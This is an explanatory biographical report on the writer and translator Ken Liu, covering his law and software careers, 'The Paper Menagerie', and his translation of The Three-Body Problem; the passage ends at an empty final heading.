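# Ken Liu: from programmer and lawyer to science-fiction author and translator

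## Software engineer, lawyer and litigation consultant

Ken Liu (born 1976) is an American writer of science fiction and fantasy, and a translator of Chinese fiction into English. He is best known for the short story "The Paper Menagerie" and for his translation of *The Three-Body Problem*, a novel by the Chinese writer Liu Cixin. The story was the first to win the Hugo, Nebula and World Fantasy Awards, the field's three main prizes, which differ mostly in who picks the winner each year. Members of the World Science Fiction Convention vote on the Hugo (Dawson, 2012, *An eye on sci-fi*). Professional writers in what was then called the Science Fiction and Fantasy Writers of America (SFWA) vote on the Nebula, and a panel of judges decides the World Fantasy Award. In 2015, *The Three-Body Problem* became the first translated book to win the Hugo for best novel. Liu did most of this work in his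 spare time. For roughly twenty years after college, he earned his living from software and law.

### From English major to corporate lawyer

Liu lived in Lanzhou, in northwestern China, until he was 11, when he moved to the United States with his parents. He graduated from Harvard College in 1998. Harvard Magazine's *Fusion fantasy* (2016) says he majored in English and computer science, while The Star's *Silkpunk creator Ken Liu takes on AI, modernity and what it means* (2025) mentions only English literature. In a 2024 radio interview, The 21st Show's *Sci-fi author Ken Liu on his writing, AI, and sentient toasters*, Liu called himself an English major who had taken a lot of computer science classes, which probably explains the discrepancy. He was "a little panicked" when he had to look for work, and those classes got him hired.

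Liu worked at Microsoft as a software engineer, then at a start-up with friends. Harvardwood's *Alumni Profile* (2025), written for a Harvard alumni group in the arts, describes him as "running" the start-up, while Liu told The 21st Show that he "joined" it. The two roles may not have differed much in a small company of friends, but "joined" is Liu's own word and the more modest claim.

Liu then returned to Harvard for law school and received his law degree (J.D.) in 2004. He became a corporate lawyer, a job that generally involves advising companies and drafting contracts for their deals. Harvardwood also calls him a "litigator", a lawyer who conducts lawsuits, but the same profile lists corporate law and then work as an expert witness. Liu described the job as corporate law in interviews from 2013 to 2025, so this report uses that description rather than litigation or tax.

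Liu practised law for seven years, according to the South China Morning Post's *Sci-fi author Ken Liu on Silkpunk, irreverence and going against the normal*, which covered a talk he gave in Hong Kong in 2017. The paper also reported that he stepped back from a lucrative career because he and his wife wanted to start a family and he wanted as much time as possible with his children. Seven years after his law degree would be about 2011, which roughly fits what Liu said in 2013, when he had children aged three and one and was already in his next job.

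### Reading source code for lawyers

Liu's next job was as a litigation consultant, a specialist whom lawyers hire for a lawsuit. His specialty was software. Many of his cases concerned patents, which give an inventor the exclusive right to an invention for a limited time. When one company accuses another of using its patented software method, much depends on how the second company's program works. The evidence is in the source code, the text that programmers write, which most lawyers, judges and jurors cannot read.

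The South China Morning Post described Liu as a technologist hired to interpret source code, and Liu told The 21st Show that he also testified as a computer science expert. Lawyers argue for a client, while an expert witness gives an opinion under oath on a technical question and has to defend it under questioning. Liu also read patent translations for work. He told Structo (2019), a literary magazine, that a lifeless translation of a friend's story had reminded him of the patent translations he read all the time.

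The work drew on both of his earlier careers. He said in a newspaper profile, *Ken Liu*, that it suited him "especially well" (Li, 2015).

### Why the job outlasted the awards

By late 2013 Liu had won all three major prizes but still could not afford to write full time. The Star quoted him in a headline that September, *‘It’s not like I can sell awards for money’*. The same year he told Slaughter and Steffen, in *Ken Liu*, that he could not point to any concrete boost in sales from the awards, since he had no novel out. He thought they had helped with name recognition, especially overseas, and had brought him some translation deals.

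Two years later, Liu had a novel out, and his translation of *The Three-Body Problem* had won a Hugo a month earlier. When Li asked about income, Liu answered that very few people could support a family by writing and translating alone. "I'm certainly nowhere near that," he said. Even after this second round of success, he could not yet support his family that way. Royalties reach authors slowly, however, so his remark is little evidence of what either book eventually earned.

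Liu wrote on the train between Stoughton, Massachusetts, and Boston. The ride took about 45 minutes each way, enough for 500 words or so, according to The World's *Ken Liu’s fiction draws on Chinese radio, Greek myths and American sci-fi* (2016). If that means 500 words a ride, a 5,000-word story would take ten rides, or one working week, to draft, and a long novel would take much longer. Liu told The 21st Show that he wrote short stories "largely not by choice", because his job left no sustained stretches for anything longer. He also said he was impatient and liked the quick validation of a sale.

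Sources disagree about when he left consulting to write full time. Harvard Magazine described him as still consulting in late 2016. In Hong Kong in 2017, he told his audience that he could make the trip only because he was no longer bound by vacation days, and that he was "trying the experiment of going full-time". Later accounts put the change two or three years later. In Manifold's *Ken Liu* (2025), a podcast episode released on 13 February 2025, he told the physicist Steve Hsu that he had gone full time "5, 6 years ago", which would mean 2019 or early 2020. Harvardwood's "five years ago", from October 2025, would mean 2020.

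The 2017 statement deserves the most weight, because Liu was describing his situation at the time, whereas in 2025 he was estimating from memory. He may have kept some consulting work for another couple of years after 2017, which would reconcile the dates, but this is a guess. He probably began writing full time in 2017 and may have regarded the change as permanent only later.

Liu has given two reasons for leaving consulting. The work left him too little time to write, according to the South China Morning Post, and he told The 21st Show that his publishing "side gig" had grown big enough to replace his day job.

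### Legal guides for other writers

Liu also used his legal training to help other authors. In 2013, while consulting on patent cases, he wrote three guides for the SFWA's blog. *Essays*, a list on his website, dates them to February, March and August of that year.

In *The Benefits of Copyright Registration*, Liu explains why authors should register a copyright that already exists as soon as the words are on the page, a question that confuses many writers. He uses a plain question-and-answer format and cites the section of the statute after each point. An author has to register before suing anyone for infringement. Registering within three months of publication also lets the author claim statutory damages, which don't require proof of loss. A court can award $750 to $30,000 per work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was willful. An author who can't claim statutory damages has to show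 how many sales were lost to a pirate website, or what the site earned from the story, and usually has to pay a lawyer to do it. Liu's example is a file-sharing case in which a jury awarded $22,500 for each of 30 songs, or $675,000 in total.

Online registration then cost $35 per work, and Liu compared it to cheap insurance. He also pointed out a drawback for writers like himself, since stories already published in separate magazines generally need separate applications. Registering a dozen such stories would have cost $420.

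The March guide covers the takedown notice, a formal request under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act that a website remove an infringing copy. Liu wrote it for people who send these notices and for people who receive one they think has no merit. The Authors Guild, another American writers' organization, recommends the guide to its readers for the practical details of writing a notice.

The August guide, *A Second Bite at the Apple*, is the most technical. American law lets authors cancel an old contract and take back their rights, even if the contract says otherwise. Congress created this right because nobody knows what a book is worth when a new author signs it away. Liu sets out the timetable for contracts signed since 1978. The author can end the grant during a five-year window that opens 35 years after signing. If the contract covers publication, as a book contract does, the window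 opens 35 years after publication or 40 years after signing, whichever comes first. The author must also give the publisher between two and ten years' notice. An author who misses the window or sends a defective notice can lose the chance to reclaim the rights.

These guides are the clearest surviving example of Liu combining his professions. He takes a body of rules, finds the conditions and deadlines that matter to a working writer, and sets them out in an order the writer can follow, much as a programmer does when documenting a system.

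He later did similar work in committee. SFWA's *Model Magazine Contract* (2017) lists him among the five members who worked on its 2015–2016 revision. The contract prints plain-language notes beside many of its clauses, and one clause bars the publisher from supplying a story to any computer program that alters its text, such as software that removes profanity. The committee published the contract jointly and did not say who drafted what, so it is unclear whether Liu wrote that clause. SFWA's *Model Reversion Clause* (2020), a template for the part of a book contract that returns rights to the author, names Liu as an advisor.

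### Symbolic engineering

In ArtReview's *Ken Liu* (2016), a conversation with the artist Heman Chong, Liu said that the programmer, the lawyer and the poet all build objects out of symbols to achieve a goal within a system of rules. He called fiction writing another form of "symbolic engineering".

| | What they build | What it is for | Whose rules apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmer | A program | Trading stocks, for instance | The syntax of the programming language |
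| Lawyer | A contract or a brief | Settling the terms of a collaboration, or persuading a judge | The legal system |
| Poet | A poem | Giving the reader an emotional experience | The stock of tropes and images in the language |

Liu added that all three value elegance, concision, precision and novelty.

Liu himself pointed out a limit to the comparison when Hsu raised the subject on Manifold, which is that people interpret stories rather than executing them as a machine executes a program. In Liu's view, a program exactly embodies what the programmer had in mind, and it works if it passes its unit tests, the small automatic checks that programmers write for their code. A story has no such test. Borrowing from the novelist Ursula K. Le Guin, Liu said that a writer uses words to say what words cannot say. A reader may come away with something the writer never intended without either of them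 having failed. He said he had been deeply moved when a reader described finding something quite different in one of his stories.

He overstates the case for programs. A program with a bug does something its programmer did not have in mind, and Liu spent years explaining to lawyers what other people's code actually did. The contrast also leaves out the lawyer, who seems to belong somewhere in the middle. A contract or a statute is supposed to be as exact as code, yet people have to interpret it, and they disagree. In an example from Liu's guide to termination rights, Congress wrote that authors could cancel their old contracts "notwithstanding any agreement to the contrary". Courts nevertheless held that a new contract replacing the old one was not an agreement to the contrary, so some authors' heirs lost their rights. A judge who reads a text against its apparent meaning can cost someone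 a great deal of money, which a reader of fiction rarely does.

Liu gave another reason for caution when he was asked on Manifold whether he had always wanted to write. He said that people's life stories are often "just random events, one after the other", and that people make sense of them afterwards. He said he could find a lifelong wish to make things out of symbols, but only by squinting. He could also imagine having become a mathematician, as he expected in high school, or a computer science researcher, which very nearly happened. He had made much the same point to ArtReview, where he complained of the "retrospective neatness" of stories about how writers become writers.

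Symbolic engineering is open to the same objection. Liu proposed the idea in 2016, after he had already been a programmer, a lawyer and a published author, and it describes what these jobs had in common, not why he took them. He left corporate law to have more time with his children and stayed in consulting for the income.

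## “The Paper Menagerie” and its three awards

Liu published his first story in 2002, two years before he finished law school. He published almost nothing for much of the next decade, then won the three awards for “The Paper Menagerie” in 2012.

### First sales

Liu had written through high school and college, but only for himself. After college he joined online critique groups, where writers comment on each other's drafts, and started submitting stories. Most magazines still wanted paper manuscripts with a stamped return envelope, and each answer took months. He told the literary scholar Jing Tsu, in *Paper Animals*, that he had a folder full of rejection slips before an anthology accepted a story.

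That story was "Carthaginian Rose", about uploading a human mind to a computer. A year later "Gossamer" made him a finalist in Writers of the Future, a contest for beginners. The organizers printed it in their 2003 anthology and invited him to a workshop in Los Angeles, where the students had to write a story in twenty-four hours. Liu recalled in the science-fiction magazine Lightspeed that the novelist Tim Powers walked around the room giving each student an object to write about, and picked an ice cube out of Liu's soda. Liu wrote "State Change", about a woman whose soul is an ice cube she has to keep frozen. A classmate editing an anthology told him to submit it, and it came out in 2004. "The Paper Menagerie" also turns a figure of speech into an object someone has to look after.

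### The story nobody would buy

Liu then nearly stopped publishing. *Ken Liu bibliography* on Kris Yotam's wiki lists two stories in 2004, one in 2007 and nothing until 2009. He was working in corporate law by then, but he doesn't blame only the job. He told Collins (2017), in *Focus on Ken Liu*, that he could have argued his life was too hectic, "but really I was obsessing over a single story". He thought it was his best work, but it wasn't selling, and after a while it became easier to do nothing.

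He didn't name the story there, but in 2013 he had twice identified it as "Single-Bit Error". In an interview with the writer Luc Reid, he described revising it and sending it out over and over instead of writing anything new, and called this "a supreme act of stupidity". He also told Stufflebeam (2013), in *SSR Extra*, that the story's rejections had made him give up writing for some time.

*Single-Bit Error* (Liu, 2009) follows Tyler, a database programmer in love with Lydia, whose faith rests on a vision of an angel. Lydia dies in a car crash after a particle from an exploded star flips one bit in the memory of the cruise control. Tyler decides that a similar fault in her brain caused her vision. He wants to join her in Heaven but must believe in it first, so he tries to cause the same fault in himself, starting by starving in the desert. Liu took the technical idea from a research paper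 on using memory errors to defeat a programming language's safeguards. The story was hard to sell, perhaps partly because readers need patience for both programming languages and theology.

Sumana Harihareswara and Leonard Richardson eventually bought the story for *Thoughtcrime Experiments*, the only anthology they edited, which they funded largely themselves. They suspected that magazines were turning away good stories for lack of editors, so they asked for work that had been rejected several times. Richardson's *Appendix A* reports that they received 241 submissions and bought nine, at $200 each. They released the book on 26 April 2009. In *"Thoughtcrime Experiments", Four Years On*, Harihareswara (2013) wrote that it was thrilling to have helped restart Liu's career. Liu gives the anthology the credit, although the magazine *Science Fiction World* also published a Chinese translation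 of the story in April 2009.

Richardson also asked the nine authors how many rejections each story had already collected. The highest number was nine, so "Single-Bit Error" had nine at most. Liu told Stufflebeam of "years and years" of rejections, but Matsumoto's *Reflecting on “Three Times my Career Almost Ended” with Author Ken Liu* reports that he put the time at almost two years in a 2021 talk. Nine magazines at three months each would take a little over two years. The shorter figure is therefore probably about right for the time he spent submitting the story, and he had stopped submitting it for much of the remaining gap.

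Liu told Reid that the sale made him see that he needed only one editor and one reader who understood a story. He stopped trying to guess what the market wanted. Around the same time he began to read Chinese science-fiction writers, which encouraged him to explore East Asian history in his own work. In an April 2013 interview for Locus' *Spotlight on*, he gave a simpler but compatible explanation, saying that around 2010 he had decided to write more and to practise deliberately.

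By Collins's count, Liu published four stories in 2010 and twenty-one in 2011. His working habits changed less than his publication count. At the end of 2011 he wrote on his blog that he had about doubled his submissions that year and more than doubled his acceptances. In September he had complained there that a toddler and a "very demanding new job" had kept him from writing anything for a long while. He must have written many of the 2011 stories before then.

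### The plot

One of the twenty-one was "The Paper Menagerie", which *The Magazine of Fantasy & Science Fiction* printed in its March/April issue. The narrator, Jack, grows up in Connecticut with an American father and a Chinese mother. His father chose her from a catalogue of women looking for husbands abroad, and she speaks little English. When Jack is small and won't stop crying, she folds a tiger out of old Christmas wrapping paper and breathes into it, and the tiger comes to life. She makes him a menagerie this way.

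As Jack gets older, he learns to be ashamed of her. A neighbour's boy with a *Star Wars* figure calls the tiger trash and tears it. Other children mock Jack at school. He demands American toys, tells his mother to speak English and stops answering her in Chinese. He packs the animals into a box. She tries to speak English, but does so badly, and eventually they hardly talk. She dies of cancer when he is in college and preoccupied with job interviews.

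Later, on Qingming, the spring festival when Chinese families remember their dead, the tiger moves again and unfolds itself. Jack's mother had written him a letter in Chinese on the inside of the paper. He can't read Chinese, so he asks a stranger to read it to him. In it she describes a childhood of hunger, the loss of her parents, and the years in Hong Kong before his father found her. She says she was happy when Jack was small because she could talk to him in her own language, and she asks why he stopped talking to her. Jack writes the Chinese character for love on the paper and folds the tiger up again.

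The magic animals give Jack something definite to reject, though most of the plot would work without them, since a son could simply find a letter in a box. He and his mother can share the animals without English, and for a few years they are what the two have in common, so when he shuts them away the reader can see him shutting her out. Her breath keeps them moving, and they go still when she dies. The letter then reaches him through the toy that had embarrassed him. Liu told Tsu that he likes to write stories that "literalize metaphors", and gave a mother's love in the form of paper animals as an example.

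The story also reworks a problem from "Single-Bit Error", whether to trust what one remembers or sees. In that story, Tyler learns that his painful childhood memory of making his grandmother cry can't be true, and when he finally sees the angel, he reasons that away too. After his mother's death, Jack looks at the motionless animals and wonders whether he only imagined that they had once been alive, but his memory is right.

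Reid understood that accounts by Chinese mail-order wives had inspired the story. Liu replied that he uses personal narratives to train his empathy, and that we have to understand the past through the people who lived it. This may explain why the mother's letter is so long and plain. For most of the story the reader knows her only through a son who isn't listening, but the letter is her own account of her life.

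### The sweep

"The Paper Menagerie" won the Nebula for best short story in May 2012. It then won the Hugo for best short story in Chicago on 2 September and the World Fantasy Award for short fiction in November. It was the first work of fiction of any length to win all three.

The Hugo administrators publish their vote counts, so the margin there is known. Chicon 7, that year's World Science Fiction Convention, received 593 nominating ballots for best short story. The other finalists, as listed in The Hugo Awards' *2012 Hugo Awards*, were:

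- E. Lily Yu, "The Cartographer Wasps and the Anarchist Bees"
- Mike Resnick, "The Homecoming"
- Nancy Fulda, "Movement"
- John Scalzi, "Shadow War of the Night Dragons", a spoof

Hugo voters rank the finalists, and each round of counting eliminates the story with the fewest votes and passes its ballots to the voters' next choices. Liu led by 100 votes on the first count and won by 210, with Yu second, according to From the Heart of Europe's *2012 Hugo voting analysis*. That was a comfortable margin, given that members cast 1,922 final ballots across all categories and that year's novella award was decided by 35 votes.

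Liu was also a finalist for that novella award, with "The Man Who Ended History: A Documentary", and came fourth of six. The story is written as a script for a television documentary, in which time travel lets people witness the crimes of Unit 731, the Japanese army unit that experimented on prisoners during the Second World War. In February 2012 he called it the work he was most proud of, and he said so again to Reid after "The Paper Menagerie" had won its three awards.

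### Genre and the "Chinese lens"

Some readers have told Liu that they don't understand how the story won any awards, because it isn't science fiction. "Of course it's not sci-fi," he answered on Manifold. "What made you think it's sci-fi?" None of the three awards is limited to science fiction. The Hugo and the Nebula also cover fantasy, and the World Fantasy Award is for fantasy, so a pure science-fiction story could hardly have won all three.

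Liu is also impatient with genre labels in general. He said on the podcast that if he had to coin one for himself, it would be "tech fi", because all his work is about technology. By technology he means anything that people imagine and then make real. A folded paper tiger fits that definition, but so does almost everything else people make, so the label isn't very informative.

He objected more strongly to people reading his work "through a Chinese lens" because they know he is an immigrant, which he finds "incredibly annoying". He said he writes as a human being would. In his view, everyone in the modern world is an immigrant, because people everywhere have to leave the place or class they were born into and learn new rules. For example, he reads the memoir by J. D. Vance, the American vice president, as an immigrant story.

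Critics have found immigration at the centre of "The Paper Menagerie". SF Encyclopedia's *Liu, Ken* describes the story as an allegory of "the cultural distance between a mail-order bride and her monoglot son". A commenter on Hines (2012), *Hugo Short Stories*, who was trying to choose between the finalists, singled out its "focus on identity, culture and integration".

These readings don't require Liu's biography. The plot depends on a language that Jack refuses to speak and a letter that he therefore can't read, which a reader who knew nothing about Liu would still notice. "Monoglot" needs qualifying, because Jack understands his mother's Chinese as a small child and then gives it up, but this makes the reading stronger. Liu has been more relaxed about the subject at other times, telling Reid in 2013 that East Asian history and culture remained a theme of his work.

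Liu has a stronger case against readers who treat the story as a disguised memoir. He moved from China with both his parents, whereas Jack is an American boy with an American father, and only his mother emigrates. "I'm an American," Liu told Wang in *Interview with Ken Liu (English Version)*, adding that he writes "from and against the Anglo-American literary tradition" and is also an heir to Chinese literature. He doesn't want writers to remove specific details from their work either. In his 2021 talk he complained that the stories publishers call universal tend to be about white, middle-class men in the suburbs. He seems to object to the assumption that a Chinese mother can only stand for China, when a reader from anywhere may have been ashamed of a parent.

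### "Mono no aware" and the collection

Liu won the Hugo for best short story again in 2013 with "Mono no aware", this time against only two other finalists. He had written it for the anthology *The Future Is Japanese*. The story is clearly science fiction. In it, a young Japanese man, one of the last survivors of a destroyed Earth, has to repair the sail of the starship that carries them. Liu told Stufflebeam that he went from first draft to final draft within a week and enjoyed finding out he could work to a deadline.

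Liu's first collection was published in Chinese in China in 2012. The next year, he told Locus that he had no plans for one in English because he was busy with his first novel. Saga Press published an English collection, *The Paper Menagerie and Other Stories*, in 2016, and it won the Locus Award for best collection. Liu told Gizmodo that short fiction encourages experiments that may not work out, and that he had used nonfiction techniques in two of his stories. The book includes "State Change", "Mono no aware" and "The Man Who Ended History". He left out "Single-Bit Error", which is free on his website.

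## Translating “The Three-Body Problem”

Liu never set out to be a translator. In *Why Is Chinese Sci-Fi Everywhere Now?*, a profile for The New York Times Magazine, he told Alter (2019) that translation had seemed "incredibly boring and technical". He began translating as a favour to a friend, while he still had a full-time day job.

### A favour for Chen Qiufan

In 2009 the Chinese science-fiction writer Chen Qiufan read one of Liu's stories online and emailed him to praise it. About a year later, Chen asked Liu to look at an English version of his story "The Fish of Lijiang", about companies that manipulate their employees' sense of time to get more work out of them. Chen had paid a translation company to produce the English version. Liu thought the translation was accurate but told Tsu that it had none of Chen's wit. He tried to repair it, then decided that this was like fixing another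 programmer's code, which is worse than writing your own. He threw the draft away and started again from the Chinese.

The online magazine Clarkesworld published Liu's version in August 2011. It was the first translation the magazine had bought, and it won a Science Fiction and Fantasy Translation Award in 2012.

Liu told Locus in 2013 that Western readers knew almost nothing of Chinese science fiction because there were so few good translations. He also thought the genre needed translators who were writers themselves. The company's translation of "The Fish of Lijiang" partly supports him, since it got the words right but lost the voice. But Gwennaël Gaffric, who translated Liu Cixin's trilogy into French, says only that the translator should be a reader of the genre (Aloisio and Gaffric, *A Discussion between Two French Translators of Chinese Science Fiction*). His version was a critical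 and commercial success in France.

### The commission

*The Three-Body Problem* opens during the Cultural Revolution, the decade of political violence that Mao Zedong launched in China in 1966. Ye Wenjie, an astrophysicist, sees Red Guards kill her father, loses her faith in humanity and later uses a powerful radio transmitter to contact aliens whose planet has three suns. Decades afterwards, scientists and officials discover that the aliens are coming to invade.

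By 2010 the novel and its two sequels were the most popular science fiction ever published in China. An executive at the China Educational Publications Import & Export Corporation (CEPIEC), a state-owned company that mainly imports textbooks, thought the books might sell abroad and bought the translation rights. He approached Eric Abrahamsen and Joel Martinsen, two translators working in China, and they recommended Liu. In Writing Chinese's *Talking Translation* (2014), Liu guessed that the company also wanted someone from the English-language science-fiction world who could help promote the book. He hesitated because he would have to put his own first novel on hold.

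Liu announced on his blog on 7 November 2012 that he would translate the first volume and that Martinsen and Abrahamsen would each translate one of the other two. Abrahamsen later dropped out, and Liu took over the third volume, *Death's End*. He found it especially complex and more or less stopped writing fiction until he had finished it.

Alter dates CEPIEC's offer to the autumn of 2012, but it probably came earlier. Liu told Tsu that Chen and another friend mentioned the translation to Liz Gorinsky, an editor at the American publisher Tor Books, at the World Science Fiction Convention in Chicago, which ended in early September. Liu was therefore already working on the translation when he collected his Hugo there for "The Paper Menagerie".

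He finished the first volume by April 2013. Gorinsky acquired and edited it, and Tor published it on 11 November 2014. GLLI's *Speculative Fiction in Translation* (2021) dates Martinsen's translation of the second volume, *The Dark Forest*, to August 2015 and Liu's translation of *Death's End* to September 2016.

### Moving the Cultural Revolution

The 2008 Chinese edition that Liu was translating starts in the present day. Police and army officers ask a scientist to join them at a command centre, and the Cultural Revolution appears only later, in flashbacks. Liu found the timeline confusing. He decided that the story really began with the killing of Ye's father, and suggested moving the Cultural Revolution chapters to the front.

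Ken Liu expected Liu Cixin to refuse. Instead, he told Alter, Liu Cixin answered, "That is how I wanted it originally!" Liu Cixin told Alter that his Chinese publisher, worried about the censors, had moved the political scenes further back, where they were less conspicuous.

Alter calls the suggestion "unusually invasive for a translator", but some Chinese readers had already seen the novel in this order. The magazine *Science Fiction World* serialized it from May to December 2006, and Berlanga, in *Estudio contrastivo entre las principales versiones de El problema de los tres cuerpos*, confirms that the first instalment opened with the Cultural Revolution. A commenter signing as "jdmartinsen", apparently Joel Martinsen, had made the same point on Language Hat's *Translating The Three-Body Problem*. The post quotes a WIRED interview in which Liu says that he "restored" the order, though he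 may also have worked out the better opening for himself, as Alter describes.

Liu told WIRED that the 2008 order felt like a Japanese detective thriller, with Ye's past revealed as part of the solution. In the English edition, readers learn what happened to Ye before they know there is a mystery, so they can understand why she calls the aliens. Many Chinese fans thought Liu had made a mistake because they expected the Cultural Revolution to bore Americans.

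Liu had already helped another author, Ma Boyong, undo a precaution against censorship. Ma's "The City of Silence" takes place in a country where people may use only words from an approved list. Ma had set it in an alternative New York to avoid referring openly to China. For the English version, he and Liu changed New York to "the Capital of the State".

The trilogy's largest plot change came in *The Dark Forest*, the volume Liu didn't translate. According to the same comment on Language Hat, the English version has a new subplot in place of one that depended on an earlier, untranslated novel. The translator S. Qiouyi Lu reports in the newsletter Modality Irrealis that Chinese fans had mixed feelings about the edits.

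### The Mao suit and the footnotes

A much smaller decision in *Death's End*, about what to call one character's tunic, shows how Liu works. Chinese speakers call this style a Zhongshan suit, after Sun Zhongshan, the first president of the Republic of China, whom most English speakers know as Sun Yat-sen. Westerners usually call it a "Mao suit".

"Zhongshan suit" and "Mao suit" refer to the same garment, so "Mao suit" would be a correct translation. But the Chinese name recalls the founder of a republic that came decades before communist rule, while the English name recalls Mao. Liu told Harvard Magazine that the English name "would give a very wrong interpretation", because Western readers would connect the character too closely with Chinese communism. He wrote "Zhongshan suit" and explained it in a footnote.

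Most English readers won't recognize the term and have to stop to read the footnote. A neutral phrase such as "tunic suit" would have avoided the interruption but lost the historical association, which Liu chose to keep.

American editors generally dislike footnotes in translated fiction, but Liu told Benjamin-Pollak in *Q&A* that he always pushes back. He said his notes supply what an ordinary Chinese reader already knows. In *The Three-Body Problem*, for example, Ye wants to aim a powerful antenna at the sun. This was politically dangerous during the Cultural Revolution because propaganda identified Mao with the sun. Without that fact, the other characters' alarm makes little sense to English readers.

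Liu thinks Chinese readers of an American novel usually know enough about American history and popular culture to follow it, while few Americans know enough about China to follow a Chinese one. He told WIRED that he wanted to give readers enough information to look up the rest.

### Translation as a performance

Liu describes translation as a performing art, a comparison he credits to William Weaver, who translated Italian novels into English. He told Wang (2015), in *Q&A With Ken Liu, Translator of "The Three-Body Problem"*, that he tries to understand the effect the author wanted and then recreate it for readers with another language and culture. In Kidd's *How novelist Ken Liu is bringing Chinese sci-fi to the Western world*, he said that he performs for his "fellow Anglophone readers in the West".

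Liu finds the science easy to translate because Chinese technical vocabulary, including terms such as "ruby-based traveling-wave maser", mostly derives from English. He still had several physicists check his work. Forms of address are much harder. Chinese speakers rarely call each other by name alone, and the title they choose can show rank, affection or distance. *Laoshi* literally means "teacher" but is also a general term of respect. Translators from Japanese can leave *-san* and *-sama* in place because decades of translations have taught English readers what they mean, but there is no comparable body of translations from Chinese. Liu used several methods to convey these distinctions, and in places he dropped them to keep the story moving.

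Ken Liu also had to deal with different storytelling habits. Chinese readers are used to long technical lists, extracts from invented documents and changes of viewpoint mid-scene. He and Gorinsky discussed how much to adapt these for American readers and how much to keep as part of Liu Cixin's style.

Ken Liu told Alter that it is "very dangerous" for a translator to decide what an author meant to say, especially when the author lives under a different political system and may suffer for it. So he consulted Liu Cixin about every change that wasn't trivial, and the two became friends. Liu Cixin now recommends the English version of *The Three-Body Problem* to Chinese fans who can read it, and told Alter that he thinks the book gained something in translation.

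Few readers can check this for themselves, but the writer and translator John Chu compared the Chinese and English texts of both of Liu's volumes. In Tor/Forge Blog's *What Was It Like to Work on To Hold Up the Sky*, Chu called the translations superb and praised the way Liu replaces puns that don't work in English. He also thought that someone with no background in Chinese history would understand about as much as a Chinese reader of the original. Chu isn't a neutral judge, however, since Liu had thanked him in 2014 for helping to get the technical passages right.

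### The 2015 Hugo

*The Three-Body Problem* nearly missed the 2015 Hugo ballot. Two overlapping campaigns, the Sad Puppies and the Rabid Puppies, had published lists of works for their supporters to nominate, known as slates. The Sad Puppies said the awards rewarded political correctness. Most Hugo voters nominate whatever they liked, which spreads their nominations over hundreds of titles, so a fairly small group voting together can fill most of a ballot.

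*2015 Hugo Award Statistics* (2015), from Sasquan, that year's convention, ranks the novel seventh for five places, with 210 of 1,827 nominating ballots. Larry Correia, who had founded the Sad Puppies, declined his nomination. Marko Kloos then withdrew *Lines of Departure* because it was on a slate, and on 16 April The Hugo Awards' *Two Finalists Withdraw from 2015 Hugo Awards* (2015) announced *The Three-Body Problem* as the replacement. Kloos wrote that he was "relieved beyond measure" and urged people to consider voting for the novel.

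The novel was seven years old by then, but the fan news site File 770 (2015) reported that the administrators had explained that a first English edition makes a work eligible again.

In the final vote, the book led Katherine Addison's *The Goblin Emperor* by 1,691 to 1,515 on the first count and won by 2,649 to 2,449 on the last. Some of its support came from people who had ranked a slate novel higher. When Jim Butcher's *Skin Game*, which both campaigns had backed, was eliminated, 404 of its ballots went to *The Three-Body Problem* and 249 to *The Goblin Emperor*. Even if those ballots had split evenly, *The Three-Body Problem* would still have won by about 45 votes.

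Hugo voters can choose "No Award" if they think no finalist deserves to win. No Award won in five categories that night, as many times as in all previous years combined, according to The Hugo Awards' *2015 Hugo Award Winners Announced* (2015). For best novel, voters preferred *The Three-Body Problem* to No Award by 4,547 to 671.

The book would probably have made the ballot easily without the dispute, since it had the third-highest number of nominations among novels that neither campaign had backed. The slates kept it off the ballot until two authors declined their nominations.

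### Scholars' objections

The translator Bruce Humes, in *The Pro-active Translator & Chinese Lit in Translation*, compared Liu with Howard Goldblatt, who openly edited the novels of the Nobel laureate Mo Yan to make them more readable in English. The comparison is only partly fair, since Liu's best-known change restored an order the author had already published.

Berlanga objects to treating the 2014 English text as the definitive version of the novel, as many translators and publishers do. He argues that the versions differ in more than the order of a few chapters, and he gives priority to the 2006 serial. Publishers bought rights for 26 languages, and Gaffric notes that many of those translations were made from the English text or followed its editorial standards. A decision that Liu and Gorinsky made for American readers could therefore affect readers of those translations too.

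Other critics are concerned with Orientalism, the Western habit of treating Asian cultures as exotic and basically alike. In *Chinese Dreams*, Gaffric (2019) asks how translators become accomplices in such fantasies and how they might resist them. He told Aloisio that the American media searched the trilogy for a "Chinese" way of seeing the future, as if Liu Cixin's nationality explained his ideas. According to Berlanga, a scholar named Cao argues that opening with the Cultural Revolution encourages an Orientalist reading, whereas the 2008 chapter order puts more weight on mystery and science.

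Berlanga replies to Cao that the political opening originally came first and that the author didn't move it by choice. This is a good answer to whose idea it was to open that way, but it doesn't show how Americans read the translation. Gaffric found that many of them had never heard of the Cultural Revolution before.

Liu broadly shares the worry. He told Tsu that Chinese science fiction is no better a guide to China than Scandinavian crime novels are to Scandinavia, and that readers would probably learn more from a good nonfiction book. His publisher, Tor, was less careful, and Gorinsky recommended the novel in its newsletter partly for its insight into the Cultural Revolution and Chinese society. Readers also learn about China from Liu's footnotes, although he would presumably say he wrote them to help people follow the plot.

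### "Folding Beijing" and the anthologies

Liu's translation of Hao Jingfang's "Folding Beijing" won the Hugo for best novelette in 2016, ahead of a story by Stephen King. In Hao's story, three social classes take turns using the same ground, and the city's buildings fold away when each class's time is up. Gaffric observes that readers can take the story as a criticism of China or of how cities everywhere separate rich and poor, and thinks a translator should keep both readings open.

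The story also appears in *Invisible Planets* (2016), the first of two anthologies that Liu edited and translated. The book has three essays and thirteen stories by seven authors. In Macmillan's *Introduction* to the book, Liu admits that he favoured prize-winning authors and stories that need little knowledge of Chinese history, and warns readers not to treat the selection as representative.

*Broken Stars* (2019) has fourteen authors and is more demanding to read. Liu's footnotes explain Chinese alchemy and a ninth-century rebellion, and he advises readers of Ma Boyong's comic story about an emperor who plays video games to keep Wikipedia handy. The book also includes "What Has Passed Shall in Kinder Light Appear" by Baoshu, in which China's recent history runs backwards, from the 2008 Olympics through the Tiananmen protests to the Japanese occupation. No one had officially published the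 story in China. When Alter asked whether the English edition was risky for Baoshu, Liu paused and said only that he was glad he could bring it out.

By the end of 2019 Liu had translated five novels and more than fifty shorter works. Translating was becoming harder. China had refused him a long-term visa that year without giving a reason, and copies of his books that his publisher posted to authors there never arrived. Liu lists eleven short translations for 2015 but only four for 2020 to 2023. Politics may be part of the reason, but he was also writing full time by then and had novels of his own to finish.

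### The "Dao De Jing"

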